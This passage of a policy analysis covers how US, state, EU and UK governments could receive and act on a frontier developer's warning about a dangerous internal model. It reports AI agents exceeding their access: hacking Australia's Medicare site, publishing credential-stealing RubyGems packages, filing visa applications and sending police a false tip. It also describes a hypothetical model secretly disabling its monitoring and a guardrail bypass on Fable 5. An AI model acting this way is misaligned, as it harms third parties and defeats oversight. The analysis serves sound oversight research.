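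OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI says the legal uncertainty may at least partly explain this, and recommends that the AI Office clarify the definition and reward companies that report.

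It is also unclear whether the act applies to a model that a company has not placed on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on July 9, also took part. The institute thinks that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the act, and that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

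### When a developer judges the risk unacceptable

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and other companies have signed it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has a much firmer rule for Developer A's situation than any of the state laws. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then reassess the risks before proceeding.

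The signatory makes this judgment itself, using risk tiers it defines in its own framework. The chapter requires every signatory to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not list automated AI research separately, so Developer A would probably have to consider it as a possible cause of loss of control.

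Finding that a model's risk is unacceptable does not by itself require a signatory to notify the AI Office. Signatories send the office a detailed report on a model's risks when they place the model on the market, so a company that obeys the rule and holds its model back might never send one. The AI Office does receive signatories' frameworks, which must estimate when the company expects a model to reach a higher risk tier and describe whether and how input from governments affects the decision to proceed. An accurate forecast from Developer A could give European officials months of warning, but they would not learn from it that the model had reached the higher tier.

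The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, which run from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, under the act's timetable. It has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". The Code's deadlines probably matter more to signatories than the act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay".

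### Developer A under these laws

Suppose Developer A is a large developer whose New York staff also use its new model. It has signed the Code, and it intended to sell the model in Europe when it settled its training plan on October 1, 2026. The later dates are the same as in the California example.

| What happens | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026: Developer A settles a training plan that exceeds 10^25 operations | Nothing | Notice by October 15, with evidence of the model's size |
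| March 1, 2027: staff conclude that the model can do their work; adequate security is two years away | Nothing | No notice, but the Code bars further development or use unless Developer A finds the risk acceptable |
| April 12: staff finish assessing the risks of internal use | Summary of the assessment on June 30 | Nothing |
| May 20: Developer A discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights | Nothing, because nobody is hurt | Report by May 25 on the breach and the response, if the act covers the model |
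| July 6: staff discover that the model secretly switched off its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Report by July 9, with the date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description | Probably nothing, unless this led to one of the listed harms |
| November 8: Developer A learns that the stolen model helped kill several people | Report by November 11, with the same kinds of detail | Report by November 18, if the act covers the model |

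The EU is notified four and a half months before the crossing, but its officials learn only that a large model is coming. The first document required to discuss the danger of using the model arrives on June 30, as in California. Three states would then have much the same summary, two months before Developers B and C have comparable models. Illinois and New York would learn about the monitoring failure twelve days before California's deadline, which is a real improvement, but they would not learn about the theft any sooner.

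The European report on May 25 would be the most useful of these, because it would give officials more than five months to prepare before anyone used the stolen model. It is also one of the least certain, because Developer A could argue that it had never placed the model on the market and, after March, no longer planned to. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act allows European regulators to share what they learn with their American counterparts, so a federal agency might learn about a theft in California from European regulators.

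A trigger based on capability would produce a much earlier report. The institute's proposed amendments to SB 53 would require large developers to disclose in their quarterly reports when they conclude that one of their models has gained, or will probably gain, a potentially catastrophic ability. Developers would also have 24 hours to tell Cal OES when a risk substantially exceeds the level they last reported. Under that rule, Developer A might have to report by March 2. The institute would also require a report whenever someone steals unreleased weights, whether or not harm results.

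For incidents, the institute prefers events that anyone can observe, because companies can't confidently judge whether an episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." A capability trigger has the same problem, since Developer A could avoid the March deadline by not reaching a conclusion, much as it could under Google's notice clause. A default like OpenAI's, which treats doubt about whether a threshold has been crossed as a crossing, would help, as would an outside tester with its own duty to report. Size can still help officials decide which companies to watch, though it doesn't show when there is cause for concern.

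### Whether federal law could override the states

The White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws. Its March 2026 framework, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection. But it would not let them regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". A federal law on those terms would probably override the New York and Illinois laws, since much of what they require concerns how companies develop and test models.

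Congress has considered at least two drafts that would override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed one that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

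That exchange could be worthwhile for Developer A, because one federal agency that can act against all of its rivals is probably more useful than three state offices that hold similar summaries and have no authority to restrain those rivals. A bill that removed the state duties without a federal replacement would be much worse, since a three-year gap in reporting would be longer than the two years Developer A needs to finish its security.

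Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Both state laws therefore look likely to take effect on schedule.

The administration can also go to court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The department has since supported xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case shows that the department is willing to take a developer's side against a state, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to the frontier laws, because the ban has little in common with a duty to report incidents.

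A federal reporting standard could replace part of the state laws without overriding them. New York, like California, may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of its own, but developers in New York must also send the state's office a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits. However, a developer that follows the substitute can count as complying with the whole Illinois act, so the state might stop receiving summaries about internal models as well as incident reports.

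## Legal powers a government could use after a notice

Even a complete and honest notice from Developer A would help only if the officials who read it could act on it. They might want to get more information, require better safeguards, stop training or internal use, or stop a release. Each of these needs a separate legal power. Before a model has harmed anyone, most governments can get some information and several can delay a release, but hardly any has a clear power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Delaying a release would not address the danger in Developer A's case, which comes from a model that never leaves its servers.

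### Information under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, gives the US president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. In 2023 President Biden used it to require companies building especially large models to disclose details of their training, cybersecurity protections and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). This is the closest thing the United States has had to a federal notice duty for frontier models. Developer A would have had to describe its security to the federal government even though it had released nothing and harmed nobody.

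NOTUS reported that tech groups threatened to challenge the order. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so the courts never ruled on whether Biden had the authority to issue it.

Biden relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that this precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read Title VII more narrowly. They accept that officials can use it to take testimony and inspect a firm's records and property, but see this power mainly as a way to find weak points in defense supply chains. They think no part of the act neatly fits an order to hand over a model for vetting.

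A questionnaire about Developer A's security therefore probably has a firmer legal basis than an order to submit the model for testing. A president could bring the questionnaire back without waiting for Congress, as long as the act remains in force. Congress extended the act only through September 2026, but Trump still turned to it in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

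### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the act is much more forceful. It lets the president require a company to fill government orders first, which is routine in defense purchasing. The president can also make companies accept contracts and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. According to the definition in National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, national defense now includes protecting critical infrastructure. The term could therefore plausibly cover a model that can attack power grids.

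The literal wording of the allocation power might let a president reserve Developer A's data centers for defense work, which would leave it without the computers to continue training. This would be a bold use of the power, which presidents have barely used since they rationed aluminum and copper in the 1950s. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also skeptical when the executive branch claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

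Ordering safeguards is difficult for a different reason. Rozenshtein distinguishes between changing the terms on which a company supplies an existing product and forcing it to make a new one, which the act does not clearly allow. He was discussing an order to retrain a model without its guardrails, but the same objection would apply to an order to add guardrails or to build security that could withstand a state's hackers.

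Funding may be more useful than orders. Title III lets the president support the production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees. If officials could classify data center security as a critical good, they could help fund work that Developer A already wants to do, and Developer A would be unlikely to sue because it wants the help.

### Export controls and the letter of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration used a much faster tool against Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes as essentially Anthropic's powerful Mythos model with guardrails for public use. Another company, reportedly Amazon, then showed officials a way around the guardrails. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*,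 2026).

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

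The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the model was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

The episode shows that officials can respond to bad news within days when they have a legal power they can already use. They moved quickly partly by skipping steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5.

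Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce gave for the controls. One law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can impose this requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, without public consultation.

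Rozenshtein finds this at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because someone who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say that the company has released its technology to them. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can train a copy on a model's replies. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer its source code.

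The Commerce Department's own opinions also weaken the case that existing export controls cover remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter on similar grounds.

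Most of these objections would not help Developer A, because they concern customers who use a model remotely. Developer A's engineers work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export law. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case against Developer A than it had against Anthropic, but it would achieve less, because it could bar only foreign employees from the weights. Citizens and permanent residents could continue training and using the model.

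Such an order could even delay the security work, since it might exclude some of the engineers doing it. Commerce would do better to offer a license for foreign staff on condition that security improves by a certain date. That condition would put real pressure on a company that depends heavily on foreign engineers.

### Whether emergency powers reach an unreleased model

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists it with the Defense Production Act and the export regulations among the most promising powers the government already had. But Bullock and colleagues thought a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new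 legislation.

Ball and Frazier dismiss the emergency law because they expect courts to reject its use to make American companies submit to government review. The law also exempts "informational materials", which could arguably include a model and its outputs, according to Harvard Law Review. A more basic difficulty in Developer A's case is that there may be no foreign transaction to restrict if an American company trains a model on its own servers.

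The optimists and the skeptics disagree less about Developer A's case than about Anthropic's. Rozenshtein can defend the June order as a restriction on foreigners' access, and Bullock and colleagues thought existing powers could achieve only some of the goals of a licensing system. Neither confidently argues that a president can order an American company to stop using its own model in the United States. The best legal basis for such an order is probably the DPA's allocation power, because its wording is broad and courts have had few chances to narrow it.

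A developer could also object to almost any order on constitutional grounds. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

### How the federal government delays releases

Officials have more influence over releases than these laws suggest. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary arrangement for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported a 30-day testing window and quoted a clause that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

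OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is probably right about releases, although the sample is small, with one company that complied and one that was punished.

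The administration finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) reports that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because developers cannot prepare for standards they haven't seen, and officials who decide case by case can treat two equally dangerous models differently.

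None of this gives officials much power over Developer A, which has no release to delay. They could still help likely victims prepare. Ball and Frazier point out that if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can draw on a response fund. The money could help utilities and local governments find and fix weaknesses. But a theft that might happen sometime in the next two years is hardly a specific and imminent incident.

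### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act before anyone is hurt, because a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had sent the subpoenas on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding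 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

The FTC could therefore probably obtain most of the facts that Developer A left out of its notice, including how well the company protects the weights. It would have more trouble acting on them, because Developer A's internal model has no customers and the people a stolen model might injure are not obviously consumers of anything the company sells.

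A deception case would be easier to make if Developer A had advertised its security as stronger than it was. In past cases about leaked customer data, the FTC has made companies run security programs with regular outside assessments, often for 20 years. A similar settlement would legally require safeguards, but such cases usually take longer than the six months before Developers B and C catch up.

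### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can also pressure a developer without winning a legal argument. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth meant Title I of the act, and that the threat only needed to be credible enough to change the company's behavior.

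Anthropic refused. On the Friday, Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today (2026). The Pentagon also tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was still fighting this in court in June. Rozenshtein noted that this fits badly with a DPA order, which would have rested on the premise that the military could not do without Anthropic's technology.

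The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon only partly supports the idea that a government can restrain a developer through informal pressure. The pressure was quick, and other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But Anthropic held out and lost federal business, so a developer can refuse if it values its position highly enough. The Pentagon was also trying to remove restrictions from a model. Officials could use the same leverage to restrain a developer or to remove restrictions from its models, depending on what they want at the time.

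The government's legal powers also affect whether companies will be candid. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June, Hegseth celebrated and said events had proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the president's Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company on bad terms with the administration might worry that an honest notice would give officials a pretext to punish it. It could reasonably prefer to inform an agency whose powers have clear legal limits.

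### California

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order anything, but older California laws let the attorney general demand documents before suing, as Rob Bonta did with OpenAI, and then ask a court for an injunction.

The state's unfair competition law allows injunctions against a business that "proposes to engage" in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent conduct, so the attorney general does not have to wait for the conduct to begin. Courts can also use nuisance law to prevent a threatened harm, though judges generally want strong evidence that the harm will happen. A court could in principle order Developer A to improve its security or stop using the model. The attorney general would have to explain what Developer A had done wrong, which is harder than in the OpenAI case, where agents had already attacked another company.

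The governor could act faster by proclaiming a state of emergency under the California Emergency Services Act, which allows this when conditions create "extreme peril" to people or property. The act's examples include cyberterrorism and a warning of an earthquake, so the governor can proclaim an emergency before any damage occurs. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law, use all the state's police power, and commandeer private property if the state pays for it.

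As written, this may be the broadest power any of these governments has over a model inside a company in California. But governors mostly need this law for fires and floods, and using it on a model would be startling. Developer A would argue that a gap in its security is not yet extreme peril, and that a state can't take over a question of national security. In November Newsom's expert group recommended a specific power to order an emergency shutdown, which suggests that the state would rather not rely on the general power.

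### The European Union

The EU has the clearest written powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses these requests.

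However, these powers apply to a market, and a developer can only withdraw or recall a model it has already supplied to someone. The AI Office could keep Developer A's model out of Europe, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no explicit power to stop a training run or internal use in California.

The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developer A could cite this exclusion to resist even a request for documents. The AI Office could reply that the act requires companies to notify it about large models before training ends, so some duties must begin before a model reaches the market. Until a court decides, Developer A's other European sales may affect its response more than the legal argument does, since few companies want to antagonize an office that can fine them over other matters.

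Developer A promised under the Code of Practice not to continue with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. If it broke that promise, the AI Office could take this into account when judging whether the company complied with the act. The office would still be enforcing the company's own decision about its risks.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no dedicated AI law, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. This can work well. For example, the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, which Ball and Frazier estimate would take people 20 hours. But developers can decline to share a model.

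Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event or situation has occurred, or is about to occur, that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property, much as an act of Parliament could. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

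The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. It would have to show that the danger was urgent and that it couldn't safely rely on existing laws. A model that is already attacking hospitals would probably meet this test, but one that might be stolen over the next two years probably would not. The power is also poorly suited to a risk that lasts two years, because each order lasts only 30 days and the government would have to keep issuing new ones.

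The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or set conditions on acquisitions, including purchases of sensitive technology. They could use it if a foreign company tried to buy Developer A's British business or its model weights. The act would not apply to a company that trains its own model, because training one is not an acquisition.

### Prospects for a federal law

A statute could settle most of these disputes. Congress had dozens of AI bills before it in September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). That month, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The House also has the FRONTIER Act, which could become the first comprehensive federal framework for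 frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill they pass still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, which would take many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute, which published the analysis, would welcome that outcome, but its preference doesn't change the number of votes needed to override a veto.

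It is less clear that Trump would veto a bill giving the government power to block dangerous models. His administration has already blocked one model and delayed another. It might gladly accept a statute that gave such actions a firmer legal basis, and object mainly to the conditions. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Those limits would also protect companies from arbitrary treatment that might discourage them from sending a notice.

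For Developer A, the most important detail is which activities the government could block. In a June essay, Dario Amodei asked for a power to "block or deter deployment", which would not clearly cover a model that stays inside a company. By November he had extended his proposal to training and internal use. A law limited to releases would mostly formalize what the administration can already achieve by phoning a developer.

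The next Congress now seems fairly likely to pass some law, but it does not seem likely to pass one that covers internal models by March 2027. Sponsors would have about two months from January to reintroduce their bills, agree on a text and pass it.

In the table's scenario, Developer A is based in California, has some British staff, and had planned to sell its model in Europe. It sends all four governments a notice on March 2, 2027, when nobody has been hurt and no new law has passed.

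| Government | Demand more information | Order safeguards | Halt training or internal use | Halt release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably, through the DPA or an FTC investigation | Only indirectly, as a condition of an export license or in an FTC settlement | No clear power; export controls could bar foreign staff from the weights, and the DPA's allocation power is almost untested | Likely in practice, through export controls or informal pressure, though the legal basis is disputed |
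| California | Yes, through the attorney general | Possible with a court injunction or an emergency order | Possible by the same routes, but very hard to justify before any harm | Possible by the same routes |
| European Union | Yes, if the AI Act covers a model that is not yet on the market | Yes, on the same condition and after tests that raise serious concern | No | Yes, within the EU |
| United Kingdom | Only if Developer A agrees | Only through emergency regulations, which probably would not apply yet | Same | Same |

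## Whether officials could judge a notice and respond in time

The officials who receive Developer A's notice on March 2, 2027 have about six months before its rivals catch up. In that time they must find out whether the company is right, agree on a response and carry it out. In June 2026 the US government acted against a new model three days after its release, but the office that had tested the model had little say in the decision. In Australia, a warning sent to a government inbox took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

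### What officials would have to find out

Developer A claims that its model can do the work of its research staff. The company could be mistaken, or exaggerating to impress investors, so officials would want to test the claim. They would need the version that employees use, which may lack the limits of a public model. Running a standard set of questions is not enough, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, because a model's performance depends on the software around it. Testers have to experiment to find its best performance. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, since it may have failed a question only because the question was flawed. For a model that does research, they would also want the company's records showing how much work the staff hand over and how often they have to correct the results.

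Judging the safeguards takes different skills. Model testers can try to get around a model's refusals with little more than access to it. To judge whether a foreign state could steal the weights, officials would need plans of the company's network, its access logs, permission to run practice attacks, and people who know how the best state hackers work. Many of those people are in intelligence agencies. Developer A has made this step easier by admitting the weakness. Companies seldom invent embarrassing problems, so officials could accept that the gap exists and check the details later. However, a company hoping for public money might overstate how long the repairs would take. Officials would have no such admission from Developers B and C.

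Officials would also have to judge the developer's proposed remedy. Suppose Developer A proposes to keep working while it moves the weights to an isolated network that only 40 employees can reach. Engineers would have to inspect the design and decide whether it would keep a state's hackers out for two years. If the company offered to stop using the model, officials would need some way to check, such as records of what its computers are running. They would need to know how close Developers B and C really are to catching up, because a pause might achieve nothing if its only effect were that Developer A lost its lead.

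Officials can act before they have settled all of this. A counterintelligence team could start looking for spies at Developer A based on the notice alone, since a false alarm would do little harm. Officials would need far better evidence to order the company to keep its best model idle for two years.

### Who would read the notice

The obvious American office to receive a notice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed it CAISSI to add the words "Super Intelligence". It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes part of a temporary loan and puts the figure at about $15 million. It reports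 that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 budget year, but drew up that request before Anthropic announced Mythos. IFP wants the government to spend more on CAISI, so its estimates may be high, but even the minimal version would cost far more than the center has received so far.

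CAISI has strong staff despite its small budget. Transformer reports that many people consider them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But no company or agency has to listen to them, and the center has had a chaotic year. In April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of the center's parent institute now fills in. The center also stopped publishing its evaluations. Reports that it had been ordered to stop prompted Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials.

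The silence matters less for a confidential notice than for public debate, although it prevents outsiders from catching CAISI's mistakes. The administration has also asked the center's officials to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics worry that this will politicize the center's findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and money. A finding about Developer A would reach the president's advisers sooner but might be softened first.

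The British institute is probably the best equipped to test Developer A's model. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The institute has also had an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which should help it judge threats from other states. It has agreed with CAISI to share research and testing, so American officials who received a notice could in principle get British help.

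The EU AI Office has more legal power than either, but much of its staff does other work. In 2025 the European Commission's website listed more than 125 people across the whole office, which also promotes AI research and the use of AI by industry. Only one of its units specializes in AI safety.

Cal OES is an emergency agency, and its California Cybersecurity Integration Center receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. The center's response to Mythos gives some idea of what it could do with a notice. Its April 28 bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), warned public bodies of "compressed decision time" and advised them to change default passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication and fix critical flaws faster. The advice is sensible, but the center drew it from Anthropic's publications, two security companies and a news agency, and none of it depended on information that only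 a government could get.

In its November report on SB 53, by Ziosi and twelve others, the Carnegie Endowment concludes that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models. One of the thirteen, Michael Chen, has since moved to Cal OES, bringing the agency some specialist knowledge. A single hire could help it understand a confidential summary much better, but could not inspect Developer A's security alone.

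| Body | Money and staff | Expertise | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | Small, well-regarded technical team; no permanent director | With the developer's agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year; over three times CAISI's staff | Regularly finds weaknesses in leading models | With the developer's agreement |
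| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | One unit for AI safety | Can demand access under the AI Act, but perhaps not before a model reaches the market |
| Cal OES | A general emergency agency with a cybersecurity center | Mainly cybersecurity and disaster response | None; it receives written reports |

The National Security Agency (NSA) is another candidate for judging notices in the United States. Under the executive order of June 2026, it helps design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models count as "covered" and therefore go through the order's voluntary 30-day testing window. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research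 centers, which already have secure facilities and technical staff.

The NSA should know more than CAISI about how a foreign state would attack Developer A. But the NSA's test covers only hacking, and the 30-day period applies before a release, which Developer A isn't planning. A good assessment would need both agencies to work on a kind of case that the order does not address.

### The Medicare breach

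A warning can take months to reach the right people even when the facts are simple. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November.

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It hacked into the site and retrieved public and non-public data.

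OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company first told someone in Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email said a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff.

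Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, when the cybersecurity team found it during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, the team began checking the claim and strengthening the site's defenses, and it confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

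Those offices learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the incident and another 29 to report it, and officials took the remaining nine. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, the email would have arrived 26 days earlier, but the deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident also gives it another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

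Most of the delay was OpenAI's fault. But Services Australia had an unusually easy job, because the flaw was on its own server and its staff could test it without asking permission. Officials who wanted to check Developer A's claims would have to use the company's computers. They could just as easily lose several days if the notice went to a general inbox.

Anthropic was also slow to detect what one of its models had done. The model filed the first of its 20 visa applications in May and the rest in August, but the company discovered them only in late September and told the State Department on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). One of its models had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The White House responded that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a penalty.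 Developer A might find its problem sooner than either company did, because its staff test for the abilities in its framework, while nobody at OpenAI was looking for a break-in at Medicare.

### What officials did with the Mythos briefing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 comes closest to the notice Developer A would send. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to more than 40 companies and organizations so that they could repair their systems. Before this limited release, it briefed senior officials across the US government on everything the model could do, including how attackers might use it. The officials included staff from CAISI and from CISA, the agency that helps protect banks, power plants and other critical infrastructure. An unnamed company official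 described the talks to Bloomberg, whose report the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

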